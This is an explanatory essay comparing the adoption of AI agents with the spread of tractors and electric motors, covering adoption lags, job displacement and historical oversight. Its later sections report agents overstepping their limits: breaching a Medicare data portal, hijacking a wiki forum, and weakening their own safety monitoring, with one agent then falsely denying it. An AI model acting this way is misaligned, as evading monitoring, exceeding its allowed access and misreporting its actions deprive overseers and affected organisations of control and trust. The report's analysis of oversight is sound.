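| The same as the second row, but no help with rebuilding | 12 | 0.8 | 6 | 0.4 | 19.2 |
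| The same as the second row, but supply twice as fast too | 6 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.4 | 10.2 |
| Everything except supply 10 times faster | 1.2 | 0.8 | 6 | 0.4 | 8.4 |

In the second row, agents have removed nearly all of the time spent on learning and finance, but 13.2 years remain, 12 of them for rebuilding and supply. Making agents even better at teaching would save almost no time, while doubling the speed of supply would save three years. Supply could also slow down, since faster adoption would need more chips and data centres sooner.

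The table assumes that each stage starts when the previous one ends, but in practice stages overlap. If staff learn while the firm rebuilds, the original lag is 22 years instead of 30, and faster learning alone saves nothing because the rebuilding still takes 12 years. With the speed-ups in the second row, the total is 12.4 years. Overlap hardly changes the order of the answers, but it does change how much of the saving comes from each speed-up.

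A bigger problem is that a 10–90 lag measures the gap between early and late adopters, which may be far longer than each firm's own adoption takes. Suppose firms start at dates spread over twenty years and each needs four years to finish. If agents cut that to two years, every firm finishes two years earlier and the gap between the first and the last stays the same. To shorten the lag, agents have to speed up the late firms more than the early ones, or get the late firms to start sooner.

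Agents might speed up their own adoption among small firms by making integration cheaper. If an agent did the integration for a tenth of the price, the four-person office in the earlier example would gain by adopting, just as it would with a ready-made connection.

If agents already in use help other firms to adopt, the adoption curve should also change shape. On an ordinary logistic curve, the slope *r* stays the same throughout. Suppose instead that it rises with the share of firms, *s*, that already use agents:

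*r* = *r*₀ × (1 + *bs*)

When *b* is zero, this is the ordinary curve. The slope doubles by full adoption when *b* is 1 and rises tenfold when *b* is 9. The table starts from the motor's slope of 0.142 a year, again only as an illustration.

| Slope at full adoption, compared with the start | Years from 1 to 10 percent | Years from 10 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 17 | 31 |
| Twice as high | 16 | 21 |
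| Ten times as high | 13 | 7 |

The effect is small early on, because few agents are in use to help with adoption. A forecaster with data only up to 10 percent adoption could hardly distinguish the first two rows, although the lags that follow differ by ten years. The slope for American firms' use of AI has not risen so far, staying at about 0.5 a year both before and after the Census changed its question. This is a weak test, partly because the Census also counts firms that only use chatbots, and partly because even a slope on its way to doubling would have risen by only about a fifth as the share went from 5 to 25 percent.

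### What happened inside the AI laboratories

AI laboratories are the firms best placed to adopt agents quickly. Their staff know the models, they have plenty of engineers, and they need hardly any outside approval to change how they write code. If agents can't speed up a laboratory's work, they are unlikely to transform an insurer quickly.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, adopted AI for programming very quickly. AI writes over 75 percent of its production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement (around 75 percent) rose from about 44 percent in April 2026 to 91 percent in September. This implies a 10–90 lag of about nine months, by the method used earlier for tractors and motors.

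But Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. AI was automating some components of the work, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to guide the AI repeatedly or contribute something.

The gap between use and results resembles the one in factories before productivity surged in the 1920s. It also fits a simpler explanation, that writing code was never the bottleneck in the research. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, reports that review is the next bottleneck for software teams in general.

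In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

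Both statements may be true. The interview covers later models than the October report does, and four releases in five weeks don't necessarily mean that the models are improving faster. AI may also have done work that the laboratory needed just to keep its old pace. If the two conflict, the report deserves more weight, because the interview is only an executive's judgement of the company's own product. But Google had some reason to find no acceleration, since the finding is part of its assessment of the risk of losing control of its models.

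Anthropic, by contrast, is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had a small team at the company for eleven weeks. Its main estimate is 1.9 times the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. On those figures, AI alone made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast.

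Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

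However, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that the assessment appeared shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, and describes it as commissioned by the company. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

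Salvaggio also cites Anthropic's statement in May that Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company merged, roughly the same as Google's share. Yet the pace of work doubled at one laboratory and did not change significantly at the other. Differences in how the two companies measure may explain part of the gap, but the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much faster the work gets done.

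Agents are also much worse at research than at the known engineering that adoption requires. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. In a test of open-ended research by Kapoor and colleagues, expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents produced. An insurer that wants an agent to process claims needs known engineering rather than a new training technique. It also needs decisions by managers, staff and regulators, which a laboratory's figures on AI-written code don't measure. The laboratories may therefore understate how much agents can help other firms with integration, and overstate how quickly those firms can change everything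 else.

### Evidence that would favour each side

If the fast case is right, late adopters should catch up quickly. Firms without engineers that buy agents in 2027 should go from first purchase to routine use in fewer months than similar firms did in 2025, and spend less on integration. Adoption should speed up as more firms use agents. Law and health care should follow software within a few years, including in tasks that need outside approval. At Google, the 88 percent should fall without an increase in faulty code.

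In the slow case, firms would connect agents in days but then spend years deciding who may approve what, so the total time to adopt them would hardly change. The gap between software and regulated work would persist through several generations of better models. Google's results so far, nearly complete adoption with no significant acceleration, fit this case, but they would also fit the first year of a productivity J-curve. If Google still finds no acceleration after another year or two of near-universal use, the J-curve will be a much less convincing explanation.

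## How much time workers and firms had to adjust

American farm workers had about forty years to adjust to the tractor. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors saved at least 3.44 billion hours of farm work a year compared with horses, the work of 1.72 million people. That equaled 24.3 percent of farm employment in 1960 and accounts for 27.3 percent of the decline in farm employment since 1910, so most of the decline had other causes. Cars and trucks, for example, saved farmers about 1.5 billion hours of hauling and travel in 1944, almost as much as tractors saved that year.

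### How many workers the tractor replaced

Olmstead and Rhode add up the labor savings from two periods. For the years to 1944, they use the Department of Agriculture's estimates of the hours saved in field work and animal care, which total 1.7 billion a year. The department made no comparable estimate for later years, when farmers were also buying combines and mechanical pickers for corn and cotton. Those machines worked best with a tractor, so it is hard to separate the hours they saved from the hours the tractor saved.

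Olmstead and Rhode start from all the labor farmers saved after 1944. At the 1944 rate of work, the 1959 acreage of the main crops would have taken 3.67 billion more hours than it did, 1.55 billion of them before the harvest and 2.12 billion during it. They cautiously credit the tractor with three quarters of the saving before the harvest and none of the saving during it, or 1.16 billion hours. Farmers also spent about 680 million fewer hours looking after horses and about 100 million more repairing tractors and related equipment, which brings the net saving to 1.74 billion hours. If the tractor gets credit for all of the saving before the harvest and a quarter of the saving during it, the net saving is 2.65 billion.

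The conversion from hours to workers also errs on the low side, because it assumes a working year of 2,000 hours, while farm workers typically worked between 1,640 and 1,790. At 1,700 hours, the same saving equals about 2 million workers. On the other hand, the method assumes that farmers without tractors would have worked just as much land. They might instead have planted less and needed fewer workers than the estimate implies.

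Tractors replaced labor faster after 1944. They replaced the work of about 850,000 people in the 25 years or so before then, or roughly 34,000 a year, and of about 870,000 in the next 15 years, or roughly 58,000 a year. These figures measure work replaced, not how many people lost a job or never took one up.

### Why the change took decades

Farms used both horses and tractors for so long partly because tractors took over the horse's jobs one at a time. General-purpose tractors could weed. The power take-off, a shaft that let the tractor's engine drive the implement behind it, made tractors better at harvesting. Rubber tires, which Allis-Chalmers first fitted to new models in 1932, let them haul loads on roads. Most farms no longer needed horses by the early 1940s, but many farmers kept them anyway. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, only about 6 percent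 went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. Between 1940 and 1954, about a fifth to a quarter of farms had both draft animals and a tractor.

Southern farmers adopted tractors later but switched to them faster. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, tractors supplied 31 percent of farm horsepower in 1940, 72 percent in 1950 and 93 percent in 1960. That pace implies that tractors' share took 26 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent. In the states from Minnesota to Kansas, the pace from 1920 to 1940 implies 34 years.

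Small farms, cheap horses and the need to keep workers on hand for the cotton harvest had slowed the spread of tractors in the South. By the 1940s tractors could work among cotton rows, a machine could pick cotton well, and the war had created jobs elsewhere. Several reasons for waiting weakened at about the same time, so southern farm workers had less time to adjust than those in the Midwest, even though the South started later.

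### Where the workers and firms went

How displaced farm workers fared depended heavily on whether other employers were hiring. Boone and Wilse-Samson, in *Structural Change and Internal Labor Migration*, studied the Great Depression, when many Americans moved back to the countryside. Mechanised farms shed workers in those years. Workers replaced by farm machinery normally moved into more productive jobs, but in the 1930s many went into low-productivity or subsistence farming, and farms with little machinery took in people who had nowhere else to go.

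The share of farms with tractors rose more slowly in the 1930s than in the 1920s, but slower adoption did not protect workers from a bad job market. According to the economic historian Gavin Wright, other jobs drew Southern workers away from the fields in the 1940s, while in the 1950s workers were pushed out.

Tractors also reduced the number of farms. Using the 1960 average of about 1.8 workers per farm, Olmstead and Rhode calculate that there would have been at least 956,000 more farms without the tractor.

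The companies that made tractors had far less time to adjust than the farmers who bought them. The number of manufacturers grew from 6 in 1905 to 186 in 1921, and about two thirds of them left the business between 1921 and 1924, after farm prices collapsed and Ford cut the price of the Fordson. The older makers of farm equipment did best. Their share of wheeled tractor sales rose from 26 percent in 1921 to 96 percent in 1929. Olmstead and Rhode think it was easier for these firms to learn to make engines than for car companies to learn to serve farmers. By 1939 tractor factories employed more wage earners than the rest of the farm equipment industry.

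### Who gained in electrified factories

Electric motors seem to have changed the distribution of wages within factories more than the number of workers. In North Carolina's cotton mills, Damron finds no significant change in the number of workers when a mill electrified. Compared with mills that did not electrify, wages rose by about 4.5 percent for the best-paid men and about 3.5 percent for the best-paid women, but did not change for the lowest-paid men and women.

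Damron attributes this to motors replacing some of the least skilled work, such as carrying materials between machines. By one 1930s estimate, handling materials made up over a fifth of the average factory's wage bill. The highest wages probably didn't rise just because mills hired a well-paid electrician, since that would have raised only the highest men's wage, and the best-paid women gained too. But the mills reported only their highest and lowest daily wages, so the figures don't cover the workers in between. Gray (2013), which Damron cites, found that electricity reduced demand for skilled blue-collar workers and raised it for clerical and manual workers.

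Reports from other North Carolina industries show that from 1915 to 1926, electrified factories paid about 16 percent more on average than factories without electricity, but their output per worker was over 30 percent higher. The share of output that went to wages was therefore about 4 percent lower. Workers as a group earned more, and owners kept a larger part of the extra output, some of which had to pay for the new equipment.

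Most of these results come from comparing different factories, and the electrified ones may have been better run. When Damron follows 1,140 factories from 1915 to 1920, the effects on pay and output are smaller, and the fall in labour's share is no longer statistically significant. The finding that the best-paid workers gained most is more reliable, because it comes from comparing each cotton mill with itself over time.

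### From the speed of adoption to job losses

A short calculation shows how much faster adoption adds to the disruption. Let *D* be the share of the workforce that a technology finally displaces and *L* its 10–90 lag in years. Assume that displacement rises in step with adoption along a logistic curve. Adoption then grows fastest when it is half complete, by a quarter of the slope *r* a year. Since *r* is 4.39/*L*,

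peak displacement per year = *D* × 4.39 / (4*L*) ≈ 1.1 × *D*/*L*

Halving the lag therefore doubles the peak. For the tractor, *D* was about 20 percent, because the 1.72 million workers it replaced would have made up about a fifth of the 1960 farm workforce if there had been no tractors. With a lag of 32 to 40 years, the peak was 0.5 to 0.7 percent of the workforce a year.

Whether such a rate forces layoffs depends on how many people leave anyway. In *What's behind occupational separations?* (2019), an article for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), Andrew O'Bar reports the bureau's projections for 2016 to 2026. Each year, 4.7 percent of workers would leave the labour force, for retirement or other reasons, and 6.4 percent would switch to another occupation. Employers could therefore shrink an occupation by up to about 11.1 percent a year without dismissing anyone, if they stopped replacing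 the people who leave.

The table assumes that a technology eventually displaces 25 percent of workers. The last two columns show how much of their normal replacement hiring employers would have to cut at the peak to avoid layoffs.

| 10–90 lag | Peak displacement per year | Cut in hiring, if only people leaving the labour force make room | Cut in hiring, if people switching occupation make room too |
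|---|---|---|---|
| 32 years | 0.9% | 18% | 8% |
| 8 years | 3.4% | 73% | 31% |
| 5 years | 5.5% | more than 100% | 49% |

The last column suits a single occupation that shrinks while others are hiring. If many occupations shrink at once, the third column is the better guide, because a bookkeeper who becomes a payroll clerk takes a job that somebody else might have had. By that measure, turnover alone could absorb the displacement of a quarter of the workforce only if the lag were at least 5.8 years, and of half the workforce only if it were at least 11.7 years.

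Turnover also varies a lot between occupations. In O'Bar's model, a woman in her late fifties with a bachelor's degree has an 8.4 percent yearly chance of leaving her occupation if she works in office and administrative support (3.2 percent leaving the labour force and 5.2 percent switching occupation), but 4.6 percent if she works in computing and mathematics. Programmers, who use agents most, may therefore have less room to adjust through turnover than clerks. A peak of 3.4 percent a year would take up about three quarters of the 4.6 percent.

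Even when nobody is dismissed, adjustment through turnover makes it harder for people to enter the occupation. At a peak displacement rate of 3.4 percent a year, every current worker might keep a job while employers hired 31 to 73 percent fewer replacements. The first sign of displacement would then be a fall in the hiring of young people.

### What has happened to employment so far

There is some evidence of such a fall in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from ADP, the country's largest provider of payroll software, and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for shocks to individual firms. In an August 2026 revision, with data to June, the gap was 19 percent. Because the gap compares two groups,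 it doesn't mean that 19 percent of these workers lost their jobs. If employment of young people had started at 100 in both groups and grown to 110 in less exposed occupations, a 19 percent gap would leave the exposed group at about 89.

The revised paper finds a gap among young workers, mainly because firms hire fewer of them. It finds no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of economy-wide displacement. The gap among young workers is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and base pay has hardly changed.

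The researchers call their findings descriptive and caution that the pattern weakens when they control for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that the gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. But the gap remains when they exclude technology firms or control for remote work and for exposure to higher interest rates.

France shows a similar pattern. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that since the end of 2022 permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. Terminations have also fallen, and firms that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from other firms in total employment. The drop in both hires and terminations could mean that firms are adjusting through hiring, but it could also reflect a cautious job market in which people stay in their jobs.

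Other studies find little or no effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at June, July and August 2026, when new graduates were looking for their first jobs. Their unemployment rate did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without a degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but had not looked for one recently added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

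This does not directly contradict the payroll findings, because a graduate who fails to become a junior programmer and takes a job in a shop is missing from the exposed occupation but is not unemployed. But Fairlie and Wu's result makes it unlikely that AI has left many young people without any work.

Research on whole industries also finds no clear effect. Esposito and Zhang compared 72 American industries up to the first quarter of 2026. Workplaces that already existed in late 2022 had since lost jobs equal to 13.6 percent of 2019 employment, a rate no faster than before, and new workplaces had added more jobs than that. In industries one standard deviation more exposed to language models, the loss was 1.1 points larger, but the standard error was 1.9 points. They also cite a Danish study that found no effect on earnings or hours and ruled out effects larger than 2 percent two years after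 adoption.

Their model shows why such a result is hard to interpret. If AI improved suddenly, the hours that firms hire would fall by 4.6 percent at once. If the same improvement spread over seven years, hours would fall by only about a quarter of a percent and recover by around the seventh year, as existing firms expanded and new products needed workers. Payroll data through early 2026 rule out the sudden fall but are consistent with both the slow spread and no effect. The recovery depends on assumptions about how people spend extra income and how quickly firms can sell more, so it is much less certain than the difference between the sudden and slow cases.

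Researchers also disagree about why young workers are struggling. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reviews Swedish and American studies that find falling employment or hiring in exposed occupations, but it notes that in some settings the effect is much weaker once researchers account for remote work. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), the OECD and the European Central Bank attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to a cooling economy and a long-run skills mismatch. The same paper reports that American employers raised their hiring plans for the class of 2026 by 5.6 percent in the spring, after planning a 2.4 percent cut the previous autumn.

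Forecasts of job losses are mild. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues, most of whom had seen no effect on jobs so far, expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over three years. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) show office and administrative support losing 752,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035, the most of any major group, but that is only 4 percent of its jobs. The Bureau assumes that technology will advance about as fast as in the past and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if it advances much faster, so its projections are not evidence against the fast case.

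Nobody knows *D* or *L* for AI agents. The nine-year lag implied by the Census figures is for firms that use any AI, not for the work agents do. *D* depends on which tasks agents can finish reliably, what people do with the time saved, and how much more customers buy when prices fall. We can't infer it from the tractor's *D*, because that came from one industry in which demand for the product grew slowly.

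Today's small effects are weak evidence about either number. If agents have done 2 percent of the displacing they will eventually do, and *D* is 25 percent, they would now be displacing 0.07 percent of workers a year with a lag of 31 years, or 0.24 percent with a lag of nine years. Both rates would be hard to see in employment statistics. Displacement would peak at 0.9 percent of workers a year with the longer lag and 3.1 percent with the shorter one, which would reach its peak about eight years from now.

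## What the pace of adoption means for oversight

Slow adoption gives workers time to change jobs. It also gives governments, insurers and engineers time to learn how a new machine causes harm and to make rules for it. They used that time unevenly with electricity and tractors. New York's insurers wrote rules for electric wiring in 1881, two years before American factories first used electric motors. American farmers were overturning tractors by the 1920s, but protective frames became standard on new American tractors only in the mid-1980s.

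### An early tractor test and a late safety frame

In 1916 a Nebraska farmer, Wilmot Crozier, bought an unreliable tractor and could not get parts or repairs for it in the state. Three years later, as a state legislator, he helped write a law on tractor testing, according to the Nebraska Tractor Test Laboratory (2020). The law took effect on July 15, 1919. *The Nebraska tractor law and rules for official tractor tests* (Chase, Brackett and colleagues, 1919) explains that the state university had to test one tractor of every model on sale in Nebraska and publish the results. The law also required a parts warehouse and a repair shop in the state.

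University engineers finished the first test in April 1920, when 3.6 percent of American farms had a tractor. In a history of the laboratory, its own director wrote that the law drove out disreputable manufacturers, and that a tractor without a successful test was hard to sell even in other states. That account probably gives the law too much credit, since the farm slump and Ford's price cuts were ruining manufacturers in the same years. But the test did serve buyers in other states. Nebraska was still the only state with such a law in 1986, according to a floor debate in its legislature that year.

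Early tractor tests measured power and fuel use but did not address the risk of a tractor tipping sideways or backward and crushing the driver. *Sweden's Thirty-year Experience with Tractor Rollovers* (Springfeldt, Thorson and Lee, 1998) dates the problem to the 1920s, when farmers were already fitting homemade cages and bars. *Roll-Over Protective Structures for Farm and Construction Tractors* (Arndt, 1971) estimated that overturned tractors had crushed 30,000 operators in fifty years.

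Engineers at the University of California tested a protective frame in 1956, and Deere began selling one in June 1966 and gave away the patent rights, according to the engineering society's tribute reproduced by Invention & Technology. *Public Health Focus*, a 1993 report from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that the frames protected people in rollovers that investigators in Nebraska had studied since 1967. Forty percent of the roughly 250 people who overturned in tractors without frames died, compared with one of the 61 people in tractors with frames, a driver who had not worn the seat belt.

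A 1976 federal rule required employers to provide rollover frames on newly made tractors that their employees drove. It exempted family members, and nobody enforced it on farms with fewer than 11 employees in 47 states, so it covered only about 8 percent of farms, according to *Preventing Death and Injury in Tractor Overturns with Roll-Over Protective Structures* (2009) by NIOSH, the federal institute for workplace safety research. Manufacturers agreed to a voluntary standard in 1985, and nearly all new tractors have had frames since 1986.

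Many old tractors stayed in use without frames to protect drivers in a rollover. The share of American farm tractors with these frames rose from 38 percent in 1993 to 59 percent in 2006. Hard and Myers (2011) report in *Adoption of Rollover Protective Structures (ROPS) on U.S. Farm Tractors by State* that most of the increase came from sales of new tractors, because few farmers added frames to old ones. In a New York survey that NIOSH cites, 40 percent of farm operators said they would never accept a frame on an old tractor, even for free. Overturned tractors killed 1,412 people on American farms between 1992 and 2005.

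Sweden required rollover frames on new tractors from July 1959, and from 1965 on any tractor that an employee drove, whatever its age. Farmers opposed the rules, but inspectors enforced them. Springfeldt and colleagues found that rollovers killed 12 people a year per 100,000 tractors in 1957–64 and 0.2 in 1984–90, while the share of tractors with frames rose from about 6 to 93 percent. Newer tractors were also more stable and drivers had more training, so the frames don't account for the whole decline.

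### Insurers and electricity

The New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers, adopted its wiring rules on October 19, 1881. *NEC – History and Purpose* (Lynett, 1950) reprints them. Anyone who wanted electric light had to apply for permission, state the number and kind of lamps, and send in at least three feet of the wire. Wires had to run where inspectors could easily see them.

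A group of insurers found that there had been electrical fires at 23 of the 65 New England mills it covered (Earley, 2021, *125 and Counting*). Electricians were making up their own rules as they worked. In March 1894 William Merrill, who had inspected the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair, opened a laboratory to test electrical products. He had two employees, $350 worth of equipment and money from two insurers' organisations (UL Research Institutes, *Our History*). The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark still appears on electrical goods.

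By 1896 the United States had five electrical codes that contradicted one another. Crocker, the Columbia professor who later collected factories' reports of higher output, called a meeting of 23 people in New York. They sent a draft to 1,200 reviewers in the United States and Europe. The National Board of Fire Underwriters published the *National Electrical Code* in 1897 with the backing of insurers, architects and engineers. It had no legal force until cities and other authorities adopted it. A shared code can speed up a technology's adoption, since a manufacturer could hardly design one product to meet five conflicting codes. Bryan counts national standards among the things electricity needed before it could spread.

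Rules to protect workers seem to have come later than rules to protect buildings. The federal Bureau of Standards, now NIST, first published its safety rules for people working on or near electrical machines in August 1914.

States also began to supervise the companies that sold electricity. A Massachusetts company started selling electric light in February 1882, and a state board gained authority over electric companies in June 1887, according to the Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities' *Department of Public Utilities history*. Most other states waited much longer. *Capture or contract* (Lyon and Wilson, 2012) lists New York in 1905, five more states by 1910 and another 22 between 1911 and 1915.

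Wisconsin utilities raised their prices and cut service during the depression that began in 1893, and the state passed its law regulating them in 1907. Ranney explains in *Taming the jungle of public utilities* that utility executives came to support state regulation because they feared worse treatment from the cities. Almost all the companies accepted state control of their prices, and in return they usually got a local monopoly.

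These laws may not have been very effective. Lyon and Wilson find that utilities invested substantially less in generating capacity after states took over regulation from cities, as one would expect if the companies had captured their regulators and were restricting output to keep prices high.

The table's last column compares each rule with the year the machine reached half of its market, which was about 1951 for tractors on farms and about 1919 for motors in factories.

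| Harm | Known by | Rule | Years from known harm to rule | Rule came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tractors | 1916 | Nebraska's law, 1919 | 3 | 32 years before half |
| Electrical fires | 1881 | National code, 1897 | 16 | 22 years before half |
| Electric companies' conduct, Massachusetts | 1882, the first commercial service | State supervision, 1887 | 5 | 32 years before half |
| Electric companies' conduct, Wisconsin | 1893 | State regulation, 1907 | 14 | 12 years before half |
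| Tractor rollovers, Sweden | 1920s | Frames on new tractors, 1959 | 30–40 | – |
| Tractor rollovers, United States | 1920s | Voluntary standard, 1985 | about 60 | 34 years after half |

Tractors and motors took about equally long to spread, so the speed of adoption can't explain delays in oversight that range from 3 years to 60. A better explanation is who bore the losses. Insurers paid for burnt mills and could set conditions before they covered a building. When a tractor rolled over, the harm fell on the driver, who often owned the tractor and didn't want a protective frame.

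### What agents keep of the old advantages

Slow adoption helped overseers. While there were few machines, a small university staff could test every model on sale and 23 people could draft a national code. Inspectors could walk into a mill and look at the wires. Accidents were local, so other owners could learn from a fire that destroyed one mill before they installed motors of their own.

Slow adoption only partly limits the number of agents and the harm they can do. Last winter fewer than 2 percent of American firms had handed AI more than a few of their employees' tasks, but one employee can start dozens of agents. An agent with internet access can also break into the systems of an organisation that has never used AI, whereas a farmer without a tractor could not be crushed by one in his own field.

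Outsiders also can't see agents. No survey counts them, and nobody has to submit anything comparable to the three feet of wire. A firm's customers and insurer may not know that an agent handled a claim.

Accidents are no longer local, because thousands of firms rent the same model and share its faults. An update can change how all their agents behave on the same day. Suppose 1,000 firms each run an agent 1,000 times a week, and a flaw in the model causes a serious error once in 100,000 runs. Together the firms will have ten serious errors a week, but each firm will see one about every two years and will probably dismiss it as a fluke. Only someone who collects reports from many firms could recognise the pattern.

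Overseers of AI agents have two advantages that tractor inspectors never had. Software can record every action an agent takes, while NIOSH had to ask farmers by mail how many of their tractors had protective frames, and only a little over half replied. A supplier can also correct a fault in every copy of an agent at once, and a company that rents out a faulty model can withdraw it in an afternoon if it knows about the fault. By contrast, CDC estimated in 1993 that tractors without frames would take about 31 years to wear out, and that about 2,800 people might die in rollovers in the meantime.

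### Incidents that outsiders learned of late

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The company rated two of the latest four as critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. They involved financial, medical and government data.

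In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) describes how Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed.

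OpenAI publishes cases like these nineteen under a disclosure framework it began using in September. A company that publishes nothing has no such record, so the nineteen cases don't show that OpenAI's agents are worse than other companies'. They can't give a rate of misbehaviour either, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many runs they come from.

The records are also at risk, and a log is good evidence only if the agent cannot change it or switch it off. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on October 20 OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

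### Human approval as a limit on speed

Human approval means a person checks an agent's action or output before it takes effect. It is a complementary investment, like the new layouts of electrified factories. A firm has to train reviewers, decide which actions need approval and build software that gives reviewers the information they need. A factory could keep using its new layout as output grew, but approval takes more hours as agents do more.

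In the table, a firm has 50 hours a week for review, a proper check takes three minutes, and the number of actions grows fivefold every six months.

| | Actions a week | Share reviewed at 3 minutes each | Time per action if all are reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 100% | 3 minutes |
| After 6 months | 5,000 | 20% | 36 seconds |
| After 12 months | 25,000 | 4% | 7 seconds |

The growth rate is an assumption. It is plausible for heavy users, because the text that AI generated for the median legal employee at OpenAI grew even faster in the months to June 2026, although text is only a rough measure of actions.

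If the firm requires people to check every action properly, its agents can do at most 1,000 actions a week with its current reviewers, however good the agents become. Adoption can then grow only as fast as the firm adds reviewers. If the firm drops the requirement, adoption can grow as fast as the agents allow, but after a year people will see only one action in 25. Keeping the requirement but giving reviewers seven seconds per action effectively drops it, because they can't check an action properly in that time.

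The obvious solution is to sort actions by risk. If one action in twenty is risky, then after six months the firm has 250 risky actions a week. Checking them takes 12.5 hours, which leaves 37.5 hours to check a sample of 750 routine ones. This works only if the firm can tell which actions are risky, and the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring were following what looked like routine instructions.

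Companies seem unsure how much to let agents do without human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys in which the trade publication VentureBeat asked whether organisations let agents change live software based on automated tests, without human review. In July, 75 percent of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents either allowed this or planned to within a year. In August, the figure fell to 56 percent. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent.

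The surveys are too weak to establish a change of that size. Both sampled self-selected readers and panel members, with different people each month, and the August survey had only 140 respondents. More of the August respondents were final decision-makers on AI purchases, but the share also fell among decision-makers alone, from 88 to 61 percent. Few companies rewrite their approval rules in a month, so some of the drop probably comes from the change in respondents. The August figures are more useful as a snapshot. Only 32 percent of the organisations with agents already allowed unreviewed changes, and only for certain low-risk agents or changes.

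Caution about automated tests is justified. Of the respondents whose organisations tested AI before release, 61 percent had seen at least one agent or other AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. When VentureBeat asked which spending on reliability would grow most, human review was the most common answer, though only 30 percent chose it.

### The oversight in place in late 2026

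Governments and laboratories have so far concentrated on the models themselves. An American executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and OpenAI limited the release of a model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

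Nebraska also tested each tractor model before its sale, but it published the results so farmers could compare tractors. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A secret test may stop a dangerous release, but it can't help a firm choose an agent or decide how closely to watch it.

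Some laboratories have let in outside assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six people from METR would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four organisations, including METR, that publish their own findings, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

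METR's review of Anthropic shows why inside access matters. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misbehaviour was low as of July 2026. METR agreed on balance, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. But material that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded. Assessors can only report, whereas the Nebraska law barred the sale of a tractor without a permit.

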